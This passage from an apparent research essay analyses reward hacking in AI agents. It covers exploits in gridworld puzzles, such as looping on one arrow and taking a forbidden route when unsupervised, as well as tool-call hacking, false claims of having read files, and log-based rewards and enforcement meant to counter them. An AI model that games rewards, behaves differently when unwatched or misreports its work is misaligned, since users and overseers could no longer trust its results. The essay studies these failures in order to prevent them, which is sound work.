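| Puzzle and model | Visible reward before | Visible reward after | Hidden score before | Hidden score after |
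|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B | −24.2 | 22 | −23.1 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35.2 | 22 | −28.7 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50.0 | 25 | −56.0 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5 | 40 | −62.5 | 25 |

The post-training 7B results for Absent Supervisor come from two of three runs, because the third stalled. The 14B runs ended before the scores had fully settled.

The hidden score rose in every row, which doesn't fit Çağatan and Zhao's summary that training "fails to improve, and can degrade" that score. The untrained models could barely play, so learning to play raised both scores. But the hidden score stayed far below what better behaviour would have earned. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model without this training, completed laps and had a hidden score of 48.4, while the trained agents stepped on and off a single arrow and ended near 0.

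The larger model's visible reward was 24.1 and the trained agents' was 22, so running laps and looping back and forth earn almost the same visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the agents never tried a full lap during training. That may be why the agents settled on the loop so early, but an agent that did try a lap would have gained little by switching. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the highest possible visible reward at about 50, but that estimate comes from the original puzzles, which had longer episodes. In Absent Supervisor, finding the safe route wouldn't help either, because the forbidden route earns more visible reward whenever the supervisor is away.

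This may explain why the mitigations failed. Çağatan and Zhao assigned credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts, prompted the model to explore, showed it ten past steps instead of two, and added a bonus for randomness. The agents still settled on the same behaviour, except that a larger randomness bonus made their output incoherent. Only the randomness bonus changed the training objective, and none of the changes made the wanted behaviour more rewarding than the exploit.

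Agents can also fail when the reward and the hidden score are identical. In Island Navigation, another of the puzzles, the agents with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Drowning ended the episode early, which limited the total penalty for extra steps. A low hidden score can therefore result from either a flawed reward or a confused model.

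The visible reward in these puzzles depends on the agent's moves and gives no credit for the reasoning that the agent writes. Shin's assumption A2, that the reward depends only on the text, is false here, so the results don't test the theorem. They are better evidence for the more general point of Skalse and colleagues that a reward can be hackable even when it depends on what the agent does. The training prompts also left out the goal, whereas the user with 50 files states the procedure. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, without further training, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

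### A rule for the 50 files

A developer who rewarded 50 calls to the single-file tool could repeat the mistake in Boat Race, because an agent could earn the full reward by opening one file 50 times. The rule has to name the files. *AgentLTL* offers a notation for such rules, based on linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A rule can refer to the name of a tool, its inputs and results, the number of calls and their order. For the 50 files, two rules are enough:

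`∀x ∈ D. CalledWith(read_file, {path: x})`

`CalledN(batch_read, 0, =)`

The first line requires a single-file read for every file *x* in the list *D*, and the second requires zero batch calls. If software extracts *D* from a directory listing in the log, *D* is empty when the agent never lists the directory, and the first line then holds even if the agent reads no files. Copying the 50 names from the user's request is safer, and writing a separate rule for each name also gives partial credit when the agent reads only some of the files.

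The compliance score is

*C* = 1 − (weight of the violated rules)/(weight of all rules).

Suppose each file has a weight of 1 and the ban on batch calls has a weight of 10, for a total of 60.

| What the agent does | Weight of the rules it meets | *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Opens each file individually | 60 | 1.00 |
| Opens each file individually and also makes the batch call | 50 | 0.83 |
| Opens 25 files individually | 35 | 0.58 |
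| Opens one file 50 times | 11 | 0.18 |
| Calls no tool | 10 | 0.17 |
| Makes only the batch call | 0 | 0.00 |

An agent that does nothing obeys the ban, so it scores higher than one that makes the batch call. *AgentLTL* acknowledges that a model could raise *C* alone by doing almost nothing. Its training reward therefore also includes whether the answer is correct and *R*_dist, which measures how close the calls are to a reference sequence.

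Closeness is a poor measure for this user because it penalises skipping one file and swapping two neighbouring files equally, while the user objects only to the skipped file. *R*_dist is exp(−*d*), where *d* adds 1 for each missing or extra call and 0.5 for each call to the right tool with the wrong input. Skipping one file gives *d* = 1. Swapping two neighbouring files also gives *d* = 1, because each of the two calls has the wrong input for its position. Either change reduces *R*_dist from 1 to 0.37.

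### Measuring, enforcing and training compliance

*AgentLTL* tested how well seven models followed 12 kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model. The tools performed simple arithmetic, and the procedures required up to 50 calls. It then repeated the test with software that checked each call before it ran. In the block-and-warn setting, the software stops a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. The soft-block setting has no such exception, and it ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

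Each cell gives the compliance score and then the share of correct answers, both in percent.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9 / 98.9 | 89.6 / 84.2 | 93.7 / 91.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4 / 43.3 | 82.9 / 40.3 | 79.9 / 41.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 / 82.8 | 89.1 / 76.7 | 72.4 / 59.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 / 50.8 | 96.1 / 91.1 | 87.7 / 50.0 |
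| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 / 94.4 | 82.3 / 71.1 | 73.9 / 64.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7 / 32.5 | 71.7 / 30.0 | 62.3 / 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 / 55.6 | 86.7 / 78.6 | 53.0 / 32.5 |

Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more than twice as many correct answers as Qwen3-Next-80B but followed the procedures less closely. A reward on answers would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from a reward on compliance. Most violations concerned the order of calls, and some arose because a model made several calls at once when the procedure required them in sequence.

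Block-and-warn raised compliance in five of the seven models but lowered accuracy in five, by as much as 23 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Average accuracy still rose by about 2 points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Soft-block lowered accuracy in all seven models and compliance in three, because an agent that loses its run can't recover from the mistake.

For the 50 files, this kind of software can stop a batch call before it happens. It can't enforce the rule that the agent must read every file in the same way, because an unread file doesn't break that rule until the run ends. Blocking the final message, as described earlier, solves this problem. Under block-and-warn, the agent could still make the batch call by repeating it, but in the tests models repeated a blocked call unchanged after only about 0.5% of warnings about the number of calls.

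The training experiment used Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, and 300 short tasks.

| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (360 tasks) | 56.2% | 77.5% | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Procedures left out of training (39 tasks) | 62.8% | 80.3% | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures with renamed tools (39 tasks) | 64.7% | 77.2% | 23.1% | 61.5% |

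On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls also fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so the model did not improve its score by calling tools more often. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 14.3% on one procedure with nested loops, which had only seven test tasks. *AgentLTL* attributes the initial 85.7% to short runs that passed without carrying out the loops.

These gains show that training with a log-based reward can work. *AgentLTL* doesn't establish how much the log contributed, because it has no comparison model rewarded only for its answers. Rewarding answers alone might also have improved compliance, since a model can hardly get the right answer on these tasks without making most of the right calls. A comparison that added or removed only the log-based parts of the reward would be most informative on tasks like the one with 50 files, where an agent can write the rewarded message without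 following the procedure.

### What a reward on the log leaves open

A reward that depends on the log removes assumption A2, so the careful and shortcut policies no longer receive the same reward. But the argument behind the corrected theorem applies to any reward that uses only part of the information about a run. If the agent can change something that the user cares about but the reward doesn't depend on, policies with equal reward can still differ in utility.

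Suppose the reward is 1 if the log contains all 50 single-file reads and the message includes "I read each file". An attentive agent reads the contents and lists the errors it finds. An inattentive agent makes the same calls, ignores the contents and always adds that it found no errors. Both earn 1, but only the attentive agent helps a user who wants the errors found.

Adding more of the run to the reward doesn't completely solve this. If three collections in four contain no errors, the inattentive agent's report is correct 75% of the time. In those runs, its calls and its message can be identical to the attentive agent's. The agents differ in what they would have written if the files had contained errors, which a single run doesn't show. A developer can test for this difference by planting errors in some of the files, as Shin does in BS-Bench, and rewarding agents that report them.

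The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compressing many features of a run into one number. It calls reward hacking an inevitable result, but as with Shin's theorem, a tie in reward between two agents doesn't by itself show that training will produce the worse one.

*AgentLTL* includes a check on whether the log supports the answer. Every file path, function and other identifier in the answer must appear in something the agent read, so an answer that names none, such as a refusal or "I found no errors", would pass. The paper tests three models on 160 questions about where a function or class was defined in 16 Python projects. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly but never gave a correct answer that passed the check. With a stricter prompt to answer only from files it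 had read or say that it didn't know, it passed in about 4% of runs, but 91.7% of these passes were refusals.

*AgentLTL* suggests that the models often answered from memory. Its main text says accuracy fell from 52.0% to 24.0% as the projects became less popular, but its detailed results show the reverse, with 52.0% for the least popular projects and 24.0% for the most popular. This weakens the memory explanation, although the popular projects may have been larger and harder to search. The check also doesn't count viewing a directory listing as reading, so an agent that seemed to answer from memory could have guessed the right path from a listing.

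### Calling a tool without using the result

Some agents make the expected tool calls but answer as if they hadn't seen the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking when it earns a high reward. In *Proof-of-Use*, they study search agents that are rewarded for a correct format and a correct answer. Such an agent can run a search just to satisfy the format and then answer from memory. They propose testing for this directly by changing what the search returns and seeing whether the agent's reasoning or answer changes.

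Ma and colleagues' opening evidence is less direct. They show that DeepResearcher, the system with the word-overlap reward, used a narrower range of tools as training went on. They treat this as a sign of tool-call hacking, but an agent might also narrow its choice because one tool works better than the others, so the pattern doesn't show that the agent ignored what the tool returned.

Ma and colleagues train an agent to say whether its latest search results were helpful and to cite the ones it used by their identifiers. A citation reward gives +1 for a step with valid, consistent citations and −1 otherwise. An agent could earn this by citing a real result it had ignored, so another reward tests whether its verdict depends on the evidence. When the agent says that a result was helpful, the training software damages the supporting evidence and measures how far the probability of that verdict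 falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6. The final answer might still not depend on the evidence, even if the verdict does. A separate reward scores whether the answer agrees with the cited evidence.

Agents can also fail to use a result even when nothing rewards empty calls. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that run a water-chemistry simulator, whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Software either saved the report to a file or put it directly into the conversation. The agents computed the correct value about equally often in both cases, but they gave that value as their answer less often when the report was in a file. A reward for running the correct simulation would not have reflected this difference.

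In two other tests, agents also read the relevant files or passed a check on their sources, yet gave wrong or incomplete answers. In the *AgentLTL* test, Qwen3.5-9B passed the check on its sources in about half its runs with the default prompt, but more than nine in ten of those answers were wrong. Often it had opened a file and then named that file, although the function was somewhere else. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about 17% of the planted defects even when they had seen every relevant line. The agents may have misunderstood what they read rather than deliberately ignored it, but a reward that only counts reads would be the same in either case.

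### Rewarding the log, enforcing the procedure and rewarding accurate reports

A developer can reward the agent for following the procedure, use software to enforce it, or reward the agent for reporting accurately what it did. The table compares the two rewards using the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with the same invented reference model and β = 0.5. Each reward is worth 1, and every run without a false claim of compliance receives the accuracy reward.

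| Reward | Complies | Claims falsely | False claims among runs that don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 40.0% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Claiming compliance | 55.2% | 35.2% | 78.7% |
| Complying, according to the log | 83.1% | 5.6% | 33.3% |
| Making no false claim | 48.4% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Complying, plus making no false claim | 87.4% | 0.8% | 6.3% |

Rewarding compliance makes failures rarer, but a third of those that remain still come with a false claim, the same share as before training. With a reward for accuracy, few failures come with a false claim, but the agent still ignores the procedure in about half its runs. Combining the rewards gives the best result here, partly because it doubles the total available reward while the penalty for departing from the reference model stays the same.

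Enforcement doesn't fit in the table because it changes what the agent can do, not the reward it gets. It works on a model that the developer can't retrain, but only while the enforcement software is running. It also has to block every way of breaking the procedure, and removing the batch tool wasn't enough to make Llama follow the procedure in Shin's test.

| Remedy | What must be observable | Cost | Failure that remains |
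|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the log | The calls and their inputs during training | Writing rules for each procedure, which may also penalise harmless differences | Reading files without using them, and false claims about failures |
| Enforcing the procedure | Each call before it runs, including after release | Lower accuracy in some models and interrupted work | Reading files without using them, and any violation the rules miss |
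| Rewarding accurate reports | The log and the claims in the message | A reliable way to match claims to calls | Breaking the procedure and admitting it, or not mentioning it |

The harm from interrupting an agent depends on the task. Stopping it between two file reads does little harm, but *AgentLTL* warns that stopping it partway through a transaction can leave records inconsistent. The quality of the rules also depends on the people who write them, and an agent can follow a bad procedure perfectly.

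A fixed sentence such as "I read each file" is easy to check against the log, but free text is harder, and Mohammadi's judge missed most of the invented promises in it. A reward that used such a judge could teach an agent to phrase false claims in ways the judge misses. Omissions need a separate rule, because a reward that penalises only false claims gives full marks to an agent that makes the batch call and never mentions it. Requiring every report to state which files the agent opened, and how, would deal with both problems, because software could compare that statement directly with the log.
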